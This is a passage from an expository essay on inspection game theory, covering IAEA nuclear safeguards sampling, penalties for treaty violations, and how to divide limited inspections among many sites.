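This is a good answer to the question of how to use a given number of visits, but it leaves open how many the inspector needs, which is what governments argue about when they negotiate a treaty or set a budget. The answer is also weaker when false alarms are possible. In several of the games where Avenhaus and Krieger found a robust plan, they could show that it was robust only for a false alarm probability of zero.

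In the conference talk *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) call IAEA safeguards effective if compliance is the state's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if they achieve this at the lowest cost. By this definition, the same inspections can be effective in one state and ineffective in another. Choosing a target detection probability for a state amounts to assuming a ratio of penalty to gain, b/g. If this ratio is 9 in one state and 1 in another, a uniform detection probability of 30 percent is three times what the first requires and too low for the second. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators nevertheless tried to manage without payoffs, and that the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

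Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when members of a population have different amounts to lose, the best uniform audit rate deters some of them and tolerates the rest. Some remaining fraud therefore does not mean that the audit has failed. A lender can accept that result, but it is much harder to accept when the undeterred member is a state building a bomb.

An inspectorate that can't estimate the payoffs can instead calculate how large the penalty must be, relative to the gain from a violation, for its inspections to deter. If it visits a site in one month out of five and its instrument detects 80 percent of violations, a violator's risk of detection is 16 percent a month. Deterrence then requires a penalty of at least 0.84 / 0.16, or 5.25 times the gain. Officials can't measure whether a particular government faces such a penalty, but they can debate it using what they know of its trade,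 alliances and past behaviour. If they think the ratio of penalty to gain is closer to 2, they need about twice the detection probability, however precisely they model the visits.

### What a penalty is between states

Because no court fines a government for breaking an arms control treaty, the penalty b depends on how other governments respond. The political scientist Fred Iklé thought that negotiators were neglecting this penalty. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND memorandum, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. He examined the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. His better-known article "After Detection—What?" followed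 in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises Iklé's article and asks how well it has aged. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would probably not be enough without military measures. He also doubted that restorative measures would deter by themselves, describing the violator's gamble as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the injured country merely rebuilds the forces it would have had without the treaty, a violator who is caught is no worse off than without the treaty, and one who escapes detection comes out ahead.

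The deterrence condition leads to the same conclusion if the violator is about as well off with no treaty as it is complying with one. Restoration alone then makes b zero, so the required detection probability is g / g, or 100 percent, and even a 1 percent chance of escape makes the violation worth trying. A state that values the treaty for its own sake loses something when it collapses, so its b is above zero even without punishment. Deterring other states requires measures that leave them worse off than before. Iklé called for the injured country to show that it is ready to make a double sacrifice, accepting both a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race.

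A country may not carry out a threat if doing so would hurt it, and potential violators know this. Lippitz and Strait count a violation as detected only if the inspecting side responds, reasoning that evidence without a response hardly concerns the violator. If a violator keeps his gain when he is detected but nobody acts, the detection probability has to be multiplied by the probability of a response. When a visit is sure to take place and has an 80 percent chance of detecting the violation, and b = 4g, governments need to respond in only one case out of four. If the inspector visits only at the minimum rate of one month in four, they have to respond every time. An inspectorate that makes fewer visits therefore depends more on governments, which it doesn't control.

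Forty years after Iklé's article, Roberts found many more formal means of dealing with violations, including standing commissions, review conferences and a role for the UN Security Council. He cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But the shift from two-party to many-party treaties had made responses harder to organise. Middle Eastern members of the non-proliferation treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. When a violation threatens only a few parties, the others may be unwilling to bear the burden of penalising it.

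Disputed evidence also weakens the response. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" allegations). Many of them concluded they couldn't trust Washington to get its evidence right. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. False alarms, or alarms that others believe are false, can therefore make a response to the next alarm less likely.

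There are few historical cases from which to estimate how often states punish violations. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study by the US-based National Institute for Public Policy, looks for lessons in four: Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. These cases can show how a response may fail, but they are too few and too different to estimate the probability used in the formula.

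### Inspections that reveal too much

A host state may object to more inspection because inspectors learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. The deterrence condition leaves out this harm, so it makes more inspection look better, or at worst wasteful. Lippitz and Strait list the loss of sensitive information to the inspecting side among the drawbacks of inspection, and Soviet negotiators in the test-ban talks thirty years earlier had feared that inspectors would spy. The information an inspector needs to confirm that a missile plant is within its limits may also help her government copy the missiles or attack the plant.

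To include this loss in the model, let s be the host's loss from the secrets exposed in each visit. He bears it whether he complies or violates, so it cancels out of the deterrence condition, but it affects whether he signs the treaty. If compliance under the treaty is worth v a month to him compared with having no treaty, he signs only if v is at least p(s + αe), his expected monthly losses from exposure and false alarms. The inspector thus needs a p high enough to deter violations and low enough for the host to accept, and there may be no such p.

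With the threshold of 1.5 in the earlier table, deterrence requires p = 0.31. If s is 1, the host's expected loss is about 0.37 a month, and he signs a treaty that is worth 0.5 to him. If s is 2, the loss is 0.68 and he refuses, even if he intends to comply. He may still accept more intrusive visits if they are also more accurate. Suppose the access that raises s to 2 also raises the detection probability to 95 percent and cuts false alarms to 1 percent. The inspector then needs to visit in only 21 percent of months, the host's loss falls to 0.43, and he signs. The calculation assumes that each visit is equally revealing, which is often wrong. If the first visit gives away the secret, making later visits rarer doesn't help the host.

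Lippitz and Strait avoided this problem in their main calculation by assuming inspection rules that make the visits politically neutral. Without such rules, a host state can turn inspectors away and say it is protecting military secrets. An honest state might do this, and so might a violator that expects the visit to expose it. If refusal brings only a diplomatic protest, no sensible violator will admit the inspectors. The protest then replaces b in the deterrence condition, however severe the sanctions for a proven violation. A treaty that relies on the threat of inspection must therefore seriously penalize refusal, and some of the states it penalizes will have been hiding nothing that it forbids.

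## How many items must be checked at a single site?

So far, the detection probability of a visit has been a given number, such as 80 percent. At a store with a hundred cans of plutonium, the inspector partly chooses that number by deciding how many cans to check. She can seldom check all of them thoroughly, since the most precise methods involve sending material to a laboratory. She therefore checks a random sample, and the IAEA has a formula for its size.

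### The amount that matters

The formula starts from the smallest loss that the inspector must be likely to notice. For the IAEA, this is one significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough for one explosive device. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). For uranium below 20 percent, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235. Because only the uranium-235 counts, a significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent but 125 kg if enriched to 20 percent.

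Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that these figures are not the minimum needed to build a bomb, although people often think they are. They allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Lowering the IAEA's figure would require many more inspections from an agency that is short of money, so Moore adds that any proposal to change it becomes a political dispute among member states.

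### From kilograms to cans

Suppose a store holds N = 100 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. To divert 8 kg, the inspectee has to empty four cans and leave them on the shelf with something else inside. In general, the number of falsified items D is the goal amount M divided by the content x of one item, rounded up. Assume for now that a check always recognises an emptied can. The inspector then detects the diversion if her sample contains at least one of the four.

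If she checks 44 cans at random, 56 remain unchecked, and the first emptied can is among them with probability 56/100. If it is, the second is also among them with probability 55/99, and so on. The chance that she misses all four is

(56/100) × (55/99) × (54/98) × (53/97) ≈ 0.094,

so she detects the diversion with a probability of almost 91 percent. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric calculation. It is exact, but it is awkward to turn around when she knows the β she wants and needs the sample size n. The IAEA simplifies it by treating all D factors as equal to the first, which gives (1 − n/N)^D = β, and therefore

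n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

With β = 0.1 and D = 4, this is 100 × (1 − 0.562) = 43.8, or 44 cans. The later factors are a little smaller than the first, so the simplification overstates the chance of a miss and never gives too small a sample. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that for all cases relevant to safeguards the exact calculation gives the same number or up to three fewer items. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, explain that the short formula let inspectors calculate sample sizes on hand-held calculators. They recommend the exact version for South Korea's national inspections. This is reasonable now that every inspector has a computer, though the saving matters only where each measurement is expensive.

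The table gives the sample size for a store of 100 cans. The IAEA calls detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent its low, medium and high verification levels.

| Plutonium per can | Cans to empty (D) | Checks for 20% | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% | Exact number for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 11 | 30 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 6 | 16 | 44 | 44 |
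| 1 kg | 8 | 3 | 9 | 26 | 25 |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 10 |

The inspector has to check 90 of the 100 cans when one can holds enough for a bomb, but only 11 when a violator needs twenty. The second row also covers 2 kg cans under the American figure of 4 kg, since two cans would then be enough. The sample would rise from 44 to 69 cans, and the present sample would detect a loss of 4 kg only 69 percent of the time.

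A larger store needs a proportionally larger sample, because the inspector is looking for four cans however many others surround them. With 1,000 cans of 2 kg, the inspector has to check 438. An opinion poll, by contrast, estimates a share of the population, so a sample of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one.

By the deterrence condition, a 20 percent chance of detection (the low level) is enough to deter a state whose penalty is four times its gain, and a 90 percent chance (the high level) is enough even if the penalty is a ninth of the gain. According to Lee and colleagues, the IAEA accepts a higher chance of missing a violation where it finds a state more credible or a facility less sensitive. Checking 6 cans instead of 44 makes sense if "credible" means that the state has little to gain or much to lose, but less sense if it means only that past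 inspections found nothing, because a violator that was never caught has the same record.

If four or more cans had been empty, the inspector would have had at least a 90 percent chance of finding one. A clean sample therefore doesn't mean that the store is 90 percent likely to be honest. A sample of 44 would miss a single empty can more often than not.

### A lot from a few cans or a little from many

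The inspectee could steal the material without emptying any can, by taking 400 grams from each of twenty or 80 grams from all hundred. The IAEA calls a can with all or most of its material missing a gross defect, one with a substantial part missing a partial defect, and one with only a small fraction missing a bias defect. If he spreads the theft over more cans, the sample is more likely to include a falsified can, but the inspector is less likely to recognise it.

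The inspector uses two types of test. An attribute test has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a seal shows tampering or whether a can emits radiation in the expected range. A variable test measures a quantity, such as weight or plutonium content, and she must decide whether measurement error could explain any difference from the declared value. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, describe the differences that an attribute test looks for as so obvious that there are no false alarms. Variable tests do produce false alarms, so she again has to choose an alarm threshold.

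Suppose her portable instrument has a standard error of 5 percent, or 100 grams for a full can, and she raises an alarm when a can appears to be more than 300 grams short. The next table shows what happens if she checks 44 cans with this instrument alone, and if she also sends two cans picked at random for laboratory analysis. The laboratory analysis has an error of 0.5 percent and an alarm threshold of 30 grams.

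| Cans falsified | Missing from each | Portable instrument recognises a falsified can | Detection with 44 portable checks | Detection with two laboratory analyses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 kg | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| 20 | 400 g | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 40 | 200 g | 13% | 91% | 97% |
| 60 | 133 g | 4% | 63% | 94% |
| 100 | 80 g | 1% | 38% | over 99% |

If the inspector uses only the portable instrument, a violator does best to take a little from every can. All 44 cans she checks will then be falsified, but she will probably not notice anything. Lowering the threshold would help, but even at 300 grams, 44 checks at an honest store lead to a false alarm about 6 percent of the time. Two laboratory analyses solve this problem because they detect a shortfall of 80 grams almost every time, and when every can is short it doesn't matter which two she picks. They hardly help if the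 violator empties four cans instead, so she still needs the 44 checks with the portable instrument.

The IAEA plans its inspections in a similar way. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the agency calculates a sample size for each type of defect and multiplies the probabilities that each method will miss a diversion, since a diversion escapes only if every method misses it. It then varies the assumed number of falsified items to find the number that gives the violator the best chance of escaping detection, and adjusts the sample sizes until the probability of detection meets the target even in that case.

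The search is incomplete because it assumes that the violator takes the same amount from every item he falsifies. Lee and colleagues list this assumption among the method's limitations. In the example, he could empty three cans and take about 21 grams from each of the other 97, which would raise his chance of escape from about 9 to 10 percent. The gain is small, but mixing amounts may help him more at a store with more kinds of equipment and material.

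The inspector can also detect smaller shortfalls with the cheap instrument by averaging its readings. If every can is 80 grams short, no single reading looks suspicious, but the random error in the average of 44 readings is only about 15 grams, so the shortfall stands out. The IAEA uses such differences between the operator's figures and its own to estimate the discrepancy for the whole group of items. Averaging doesn't remove systematic error, though, because it affects every reading in the same way. If the instrument's calibration is uncertain by 40 grams, the uncertainty of the average can't fall below 40 grams, however many cans the inspector checks. With 44 readings it is about 43 grams, and a shortfall of 80 grams is less than two standard errors.

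All these checks compare an item with its label, so they can only catch a violator who has falsified the label. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, a violator may instead remove material and truthfully record the smaller amounts that remain, so every item passes. The loss appears only when the inspector compares what came in with what went out and what is left, and the violator hopes it will look like ordinary measurement error. The IAEA calls this discrepancy "material unaccounted for", and a large plant with poor measurements can have enough of it to hide a diversion.

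### Several kinds of item at one site

Most sites hold more than one kind of item. The IAEA sorts them into groups called strata, such as pellets of pure uranium dioxide, and calculates a sample size for each. Suppose the store also has 300 small cans, each holding 0.5 kg of plutonium. A violator who uses only these must empty 16, and the formula gives a sample of 41. The inspector therefore checks 85 cans in total, these 41 and the 44 large ones.

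Each of these sample sizes is calculated as if he takes all 8 kg from one stratum, but dividing the theft between strata would hardly change his chance of escape. If he empties two large cans and eight small ones, for example, that chance is approximately (56/100)² × (259/300)⁸ by the formula, or about 9.7 percent, which is practically the same as before. Under this sampling plan, every kilogram he takes multiplies his chance of escape by about 0.75, whichever stratum it comes from, so taking 8 kg leaves him a chance of about 0.1.

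The division of checks among strata is thus a zero-sum game in which the inspector divides her checks and the violator divides his theft. A statistical manual that the IAEA (1982) produced with Avenhaus and the statistician John Jaech included a section of game-theoretic results, and in 1989 Avenhaus and Canty re-examined the IAEA's formula for stratified sampling as a game. If we accept the formula's approximation, the plan it gives is an equilibrium strategy for the inspector when each stratum holds at least 8 kg. Under this plan, the violator has no reason to prefer one stratum to another. If the inspector moved checks from one stratum to another, he would take all 8 kg from the stratum that lost checks. His own equilibrium strategy is to pick one stratum at random, with suitable probabilities, and take all 8 kg there.

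The inspector should check a larger share of the large cans than of the small ones. If she divided her 85 checks in proportion to the number of cans, with 21 for the large and 64 for the small, a violator who emptied four large cans would escape detection 38 percent of the time. She should still check some small cans, because otherwise he could safely empty sixteen of those instead.

The formula also assumes that all items in a stratum have the same content. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, observe that contents generally vary to some extent. The error favours the violator, who will choose the fullest cans. Suppose half of the 100 large cans hold 3 kg and half hold 1 kg. The average is still 2 kg, so the formula gives 44 checks as before, but the violator now needs only three cans to take 8 kg, and the detection probability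 falls to 83 percent. The inspector could compensate by checking 54 cans. She could also treat the fuller and less full cans as separate strata, checking 27 of the first and 13 of the second. She would then detect any way of taking 8 kg with a probability of at least about 89 percent. Separating the cans saves her 14 checks, provided that she can trust the declared weights enough to sort by them.

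### What the sample depends on

The inspector draws her sample from a list that the operator normally supplies. If he has a 101st can that he never declared, she won't find it even if she checks every can on the list. Counting the cans on the shelf would reveal an extra one there, but not one in a building she doesn't know about. A detection probability of 90 percent therefore applies only to declared material, and taking larger samples from the list doesn't raise the chance of finding undeclared material.

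The inspector also has to choose the items at random. The 1982 manual explains how to draw a sample with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. The current glossary also recognises systematic sampling, in which the inspector takes, for example, every fifth item, but an operator who knows the interval can exploit it. Suppose there are 100 cans, the inspector picks only her starting point at random, and the operator empties the third, eighth, thirteenth and eighteenth cans. She finds all four if she starts at the third can and none otherwise, so she detects the diversion 20 percent of the time. A random sample of 20 cans would detect it about 60 percent of the time.

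Finally, the items must not change after the inspector chooses them. If she names her 44 cans in the evening and checks them the next morning, the operator can replace any empty ones overnight with full cans that she didn't choose. He has more than enough of these, so her chance of detecting the diversion falls to zero. She can prevent this by checking the cans as soon as she names them, or by sealing the whole store before she announces her choice.

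Checking every can doesn't solve the problem if the operator has help from elsewhere. The IAEA's list of known concealment methods includes borrowing material from other facilities in the same state for the duration of an inspection. If the operator borrowed four full cans from a neighbouring plant, he could pass a check of all 100. To prevent this, the inspector would have to visit both plants at the same time, or seal the neighbour's cans before she began.

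## How should a few inspections be divided among many sites?

The sampling formula gives the number of cans to check once an inspector is inside a store. An inspectorate that is responsible for 200 sites but can pay for only a dozen visits a month must also choose which sites to visit. If it visits all sites equally often, each gets a visit in about 6 percent of months. The risk is then the same everywhere, so the inspectee will violate wherever he gains most. If it visits only the most valuable sites, the inspectee will violate at one of the others. The best plan lies between these two, and a short formula gives the coverage of each site.

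### Making the sites equally unattractive

Suppose that each month the inspectee either complies or commits one violation at a site of his choice. We don't consider violations split over several sites. The payoffs work as in the one-site game. The penalty b is the same at every site, but the gain g_i, the detection probability d_i (formerly 1 − β) and the inspector's coverage c_i can differ between sites. The cost of a visit doesn't affect how visits are divided because the number of visits is fixed.

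His expected payoff from a violation at site i is g_i − c_i d_i (g_i + b). He picks the site where this is highest, and we call that highest payoff θ. If one site offers him more than all the others, the inspector can lower θ by moving some coverage there from sites he would not have chosen anyway. She can go on doing this until every site she visits offers him the same payoff. Setting the expression equal to θ and solving for the coverage gives

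c_i = (g_i − θ) / (d_i(g_i + b)).

A site where g_i is below θ gets no visits, because even a violation certain to go undetected there is worth less to the violator than one elsewhere. The coverages of all the sites add up to the expected number of visits. To find θ, the inspector sets it to the largest gain and lowers it until she has used all her visits. If θ reaches zero first, the violator gains nothing from a violation at any site, and she can save the remaining visits.

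Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, derive an equivalent rule and prove that it is the inspector's only equilibrium plan when she has too few resources to deter violations at every site. In one of their examples, the gain from a violation ranges from 30 at the first of seven sites to 7 at the last, and each unit of inspection resources lowers the gain at a site by 1. The first 5 units all go to the first site, which lowers its gain to 25, the same as the second site's. The next 10 units are split equally between those two sites, which lowers both gains to 20, and the third site then begins to receive a share. With 122 units, the inspector can remove the gain from violation at every site.

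### Two hundred sites

Suppose a state has 5 large sites where a violation would gain 4, 20 medium sites where it would gain 1, and 175 small sites where it would gain 0.1. The penalty is 4 everywhere, and a visit detects 80 percent of violations. For full deterrence, θ is zero, and the formula gives these coverages:

- large sites: 4 / (0.8 × 8) = 0.625
- medium sites: 1 / (0.8 × 5) = 0.25
- small sites: 0.1 / (0.8 × 4.1) ≈ 0.03

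The large sites therefore need about 3.1 visits a month between them, the medium sites 5 and the small sites 5.3, for a total of about 13.5. If the inspector covered all sites equally, she would need 125 visits to deter a violation at the large ones.

The small sites drop out of the plan when θ rises to 0.1. The others then take 5 × 3.9/6.4 + 20 × 0.9/4, or about 7.5 visits. With only 6 visits, θ has to satisfy

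5(4 − θ)/6.4 + 20(1 − θ)/4 = 6,

which gives θ ≈ 0.37. The inspectee now violates, because his best violation is worth 0.37 and compliance is worth nothing.

| Visits a month | Coverage of a large site | Coverage of a medium site | Coverage of a small site | Best payoff left to a violator (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 57% | 16% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 62% | 24% | 1.3% | 0.06 |
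| 13.5 | 63% | 25% | 3% | 0 |

Extra visits lower θ by less and less. While the inspector covers only the large sites, one more visit lowers it by about 1.3. An extra visit lowers it by 0.17 once the plan includes medium sites, and by less than 0.02 once it includes small ones. The last six visits, nearly half of the total, lower the temptation from 0.1 to zero. If hiding any violation would reduce the inspectee's payoff by at least 0.1, the inspector can stop at 7.5 visits.

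A large site offers 40 times the gain of a small one but needs only about 20 times the coverage, because an inspectee caught there also forfeits the larger gain. Dividing visits in proportion to the gains would therefore give the large sites more than they need and the small ones too few.

The total depends heavily on the penalty. Full deterrence would take fewer than 7 visits a month if b were 9, and about 37 if b were 1, including a monthly visit to every large site. If b were below 1, no number of visits would be enough. Deutsch and colleagues mention a similar result by Haphuriwat and colleagues, who found that an inspector who can't threaten severe retaliation will probably have to inspect everything.

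The inspector still has to turn these percentages into a list of sites. With 6 visits, she can draw a line 6 units long and give each large site a stretch of 0.57 and each medium site a stretch of 0.16. She then picks a random point in the first unit and visits the site at that point, the site one unit further on, and so on to the end of the line. This gives each site the right chance of a visit, and no site is visited twice. She should shuffle the sites before each draw, since otherwise an inspectee who learned of one visit could work out most of the others. If the total is not a whole number, such as 13.5, she makes 13 visits in some months and 14 in others, again at random.

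### Where the violation goes when visits run short

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) reports from work on arms control that inspection effort has to be higher where violation is more profitable, and that violations concentrate there too. The first finding agrees with the formula. The second holds in the 200-site example with 6 visits only in that the inspectee avoids the small sites. His expected payoff from violating is the same 0.37 at every large and medium site, so his own gains don't determine which he chooses. In equilibrium, he chooses among them with probabilities that leave the inspector indifferent about where to send her next visit. If she saves four times as much by detecting a violation at a large site as at a medium one, he violates at any given large site a quarter as often as at any given medium one. Since there are four times as many medium sites as large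 ones, he violates at a medium site 94 percent of the time.

An inspector who announces her plan can do a little better by influencing which site the violator chooses. She would presumably prefer a violation at a medium site to one at a large site, so she adds one percentage point of coverage at each large site and takes it from the medium ones. A violation at a medium site is then worth 0.01 more to him than before, and one at a large site about 0.06 less, so he now strictly prefers the medium sites.

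If both players choose at the same time, more resources can apparently leave the inspector worse off. In the seven-site example, an inspector with just under 5 units puts them all into the first site, where the inspectee violates. With slightly more than 5, she also puts a very small amount into the second site, and in equilibrium he violates there a third of the time. Her payoff falls from 50 to 33, and she needs 7.5 units to bring it back to 50. Deutsch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding capacity to a network can make its users worse off.

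But the plotted payoff counts only what inspections save, and leaves out the harm that the violation itself does at each site. That harm doesn't affect the equilibrium, which is why it was omitted, but it does affect whether the inspector is better off. If a violation at the first site does over 50 units more harm than one at the second, she gains when some of the violations move from the first to the second. An inspector who can commit to a plan also avoids the problem, because she can announce the plan she would have used with 5 units and leave the rest unspent.

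### Sites that no visit can protect

Coverage can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose that visits to the large sites detect only 40 percent of violations, instead of 80. Even a visit every month then leaves the inspectee with 4 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.8, so θ can't fall below 0.8. The inspector gains nothing by making other sites less attractive than that. She needs only 5 visits to the large sites and one spread across the medium sites, giving each 5 percent coverage, and a seventh visit would achieve nothing.

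A treaty that limits visits to sensitive sites can have the same effect. If visits detect 80 percent of violations, but the inspector may visit each large site in only half of the months, θ is again stuck at 0.8 and she can usefully make only 3.5 visits. Deutsch and colleagues cap the resources that two of their seven sites can receive. The most that the inspector can usefully spend then drops from 122 units to 55, and the inspectee keeps a payoff of 10. A negotiator who wins more visits in total but accepts tight limits at the most valuable sites may therefore gain nothing.

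The formula also depends on the inspector's estimates of the gains. Suppose one of the 175 small sites has a hidden use that makes a violation there worth 4. The plan for full deterrence gives it 3 percent coverage, so the inspectee expects 3.8 from violating there. He knows his sites better than she does and will choose the one where her mistake helps him most, so her errors don't average out. Raising the coverage of every small site to 10 percent would take another 12 visits a month and still leave him with almost 3.4. She would do better to use that effort to find out what each site could be used for.

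### One inspectee or many

Now suppose that the 200 sites belong to 200 owners who decide independently. Full deterrence still takes 13.5 visits, because each owner compares his own gain with his own risk. With 6 visits, however, the plan that makes sites equally unattractive leads all 200 owners to violate, because the expected gain is still 0.37 at each large or medium site and 0.1 at each small one. A single inspectee who can commit only one violation would have to choose among the sites, whereas separate owners can each violate at their own.

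The inspector should then deter some owners completely and make no attempt to deter the rest. Deterring one owner takes g_i / (d_i(g_i + b)) visits, so each visit prevents violations with a total gain of d_i(g_i + b). That gain is 6.4 for large sites, 4 for medium ones and about 3.3 for small ones. If the harm from a violation is proportional to the violator's gain, she should start with the large sites. Six visits deter the owners of all 5 large sites, 11 medium ones and 4 small ones, and the other 180 owners violate. She also has to tell the 11 medium owners that they have been chosen. If she kept that secret, all 20 medium owners would expect a coverage of about 14 percent, below the 25 percent that deters them, and all would violate.

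A treaty organisation could not easily announce such a plan when the owners are states. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, looked for a rational way to divide verification resources among the members of the non-proliferation treaty. They chose a formal, quantitative approach because they saw objectivity as part of the treaty's original spirit. A formula that applies to every member can be objective and still send most of the visits to a few. But the inspectorate would have to publish, or at least defend, the gain it assigned to each member.

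Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, found very few models with more than one inspectee. In one of the earliest, Kilgour and Avenhaus assumed that the inspectees were independent and that the inspector decided only whether to inspect each one. They also wrote *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort* (1994) for the Canadian foreign ministry. *Determining all Nash equilibria in a (bi-linear) inspection game* (Deutsch, Golany and Rothblum, 2011) gives explicit formulas for every equilibrium between one inspector and many inspectees. The same game can describe a single company that owns many plants and could violate at all of them.

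Kolokoltsov and Yang model a very large population whose members affect each other. For example, one firm's chance of profiting from a violation can depend on how many others are violating. The inspector spreads her resources evenly over the population, so the model covers how much to inspect but not where.

### Short visits to everyone or a long visit to one

In the examples so far, the inspector could only choose whether to visit, but she can also choose how long to stay. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, considered two inspectees and an inspector with a fixed amount of staff, equipment or time. The best division depends on how the detection probability rises with effort. If each additional unit of effort raises it by less than the one before, she should spread her effort over both inspectees. If each additional unit raises it by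 more, she should choose one inspectee at random and put all her effort there.

Both cases can arise at the plutonium store from the previous section, where a violator had to empty 4 cans out of 100. Suppose there are two such stores and the inspector can make 44 checks in total. If she makes 22 checks at each store, the sampling formula gives a 63 percent chance of detecting a diversion at either one. If she instead tosses a coin and makes all 44 checks at one store, she detects 90 percent of diversions there and none at the other, or 45 percent on average, so here she should visit both.

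Travel time can reverse the answer. Suppose she has time for 66 checks, but each trip takes as long as 22 checks. If she visits both stores, she has time for 11 checks at each and detects a diversion 37 percent of the time. If she visits one store chosen at random, she can make 44 checks there, and her average chance of detection is again 45 percent. Travelling detects nothing, and returns start to diminish only once she begins checking. Most real inspections probably follow this pattern, which favours visiting a few sites at random and staying long enough to inspect them properly.

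Avenhaus and Kilgour add that fixing the division in advance can waste a lot of effort. A rule giving every site equal time each year would force the inspector to make the two short trips. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends their analysis to several countries, each acting in its own interest, and gives a method for assigning inspection staff to individual facilities.

### Detectors, patrols and airports

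Since d_i is in the denominator, a site needs more visits if each visit is less likely to detect a violation. If visits to the medium sites detected only 40 percent of violations, their coverage would have to double to 50 percent, and full deterrence would take about 18.5 visits instead of 13.5. Sending teams where their instruments work best may produce more results, but it makes the other sites safer for a violator.

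*Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) studies this problem for pipelines and similar networks. An attacker damages several components, and a defender places a few detectors to keep the number of undetected attacks as low as possible. Each detector monitors part of the network with its own detection probability, which can vary by location. For example, an infrared camera that can find a gas leak above ground may miss one in a buried pipe.

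When the areas that detectors monitor overlap, the simple formula no longer works, because the value of each detector depends on where the others are. A large network also has too many possible plans to list. There are over 80 billion ways to choose 6 sites out of 200, for example. One method that Bahamondes and Dahan use starts with a small selection of placements and solves the game for those. It then finds the placement that would do best against the attacker's resulting plan, adds it to the selection and solves the game again, repeating these steps until no new placement helps. Finding the best placement is a hard problem, so they also give faster approximations. They tested the methods on gas networks in the United States and Europe.

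In an earlier paper, *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017) study how many detectors a defender needs to reach a given detection rate, assuming that detectors never fail within their range. Suppose she could monitor the whole network from 20 locations but no fewer. If she places 8 detectors at random among those 20, every component has at least a 40 percent chance of being monitored. Suppose the network also has 20 components so far apart that no detector can monitor two of them. An attacker who chooses among these at random faces at most a 40 percent risk of detection, because 8 detectors can monitor at most 8 of them. The detection rate is then exactly 40 percent. If there were only 16 such components, the rate would be between 40 and 50 percent. Dahan and colleagues also prove that the rate doesn't depend on the number of attacks, as long as there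 are fewer attacks than these separate components, so the defender doesn't need to know exactly how many attacks the attacker can make.

Games of this kind, in which a defender randomises patrols or guards and an attacker chooses a target, are called security games. The best-known application is at Los Angeles International Airport, where police began using a program called ARMOR in 2007 to choose where to set up vehicle checkpoints and when to send dog teams to each terminal. The program, which Pita and colleagues described in 2008, treats the police as the leader, on the assumption that an attacker will watch their routine before acting.

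The evidence that such programs prevent attacks is weak, mainly because attacks are so rare. If an airport without the program had a 2 percent chance of an attack each year, and the program halved that risk, a researcher would need records from more than 2,000 airport-years with the program, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can show that the schedules are harder to predict than the handmade ones they replaced and that they perform better in simulations, but those simulations rely on payoffs that the programmer chose for the attacker.

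### Random visits or targeted ones?

The formula ignores suspicion, but inspectors have tips, past results and satellite images, and usually want to go where they expect to find something. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used a field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, to test how much this judgement is worth. They doubled the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. A control group had only the usual inspections, which officials assigned as they saw fit.

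The plants with twice as many inspections complied only slightly more. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that the regulator normally gave half of the plants less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though the regulator had rather poor information about which plants were polluting.

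The threefold difference comes from the model. The experiment compared plants that had extra random visits with plants that had none, not random visits with an equal number of chosen ones. It did show directly that the extra visits achieved little, which is a serious reason to doubt that random inspection is good in itself.

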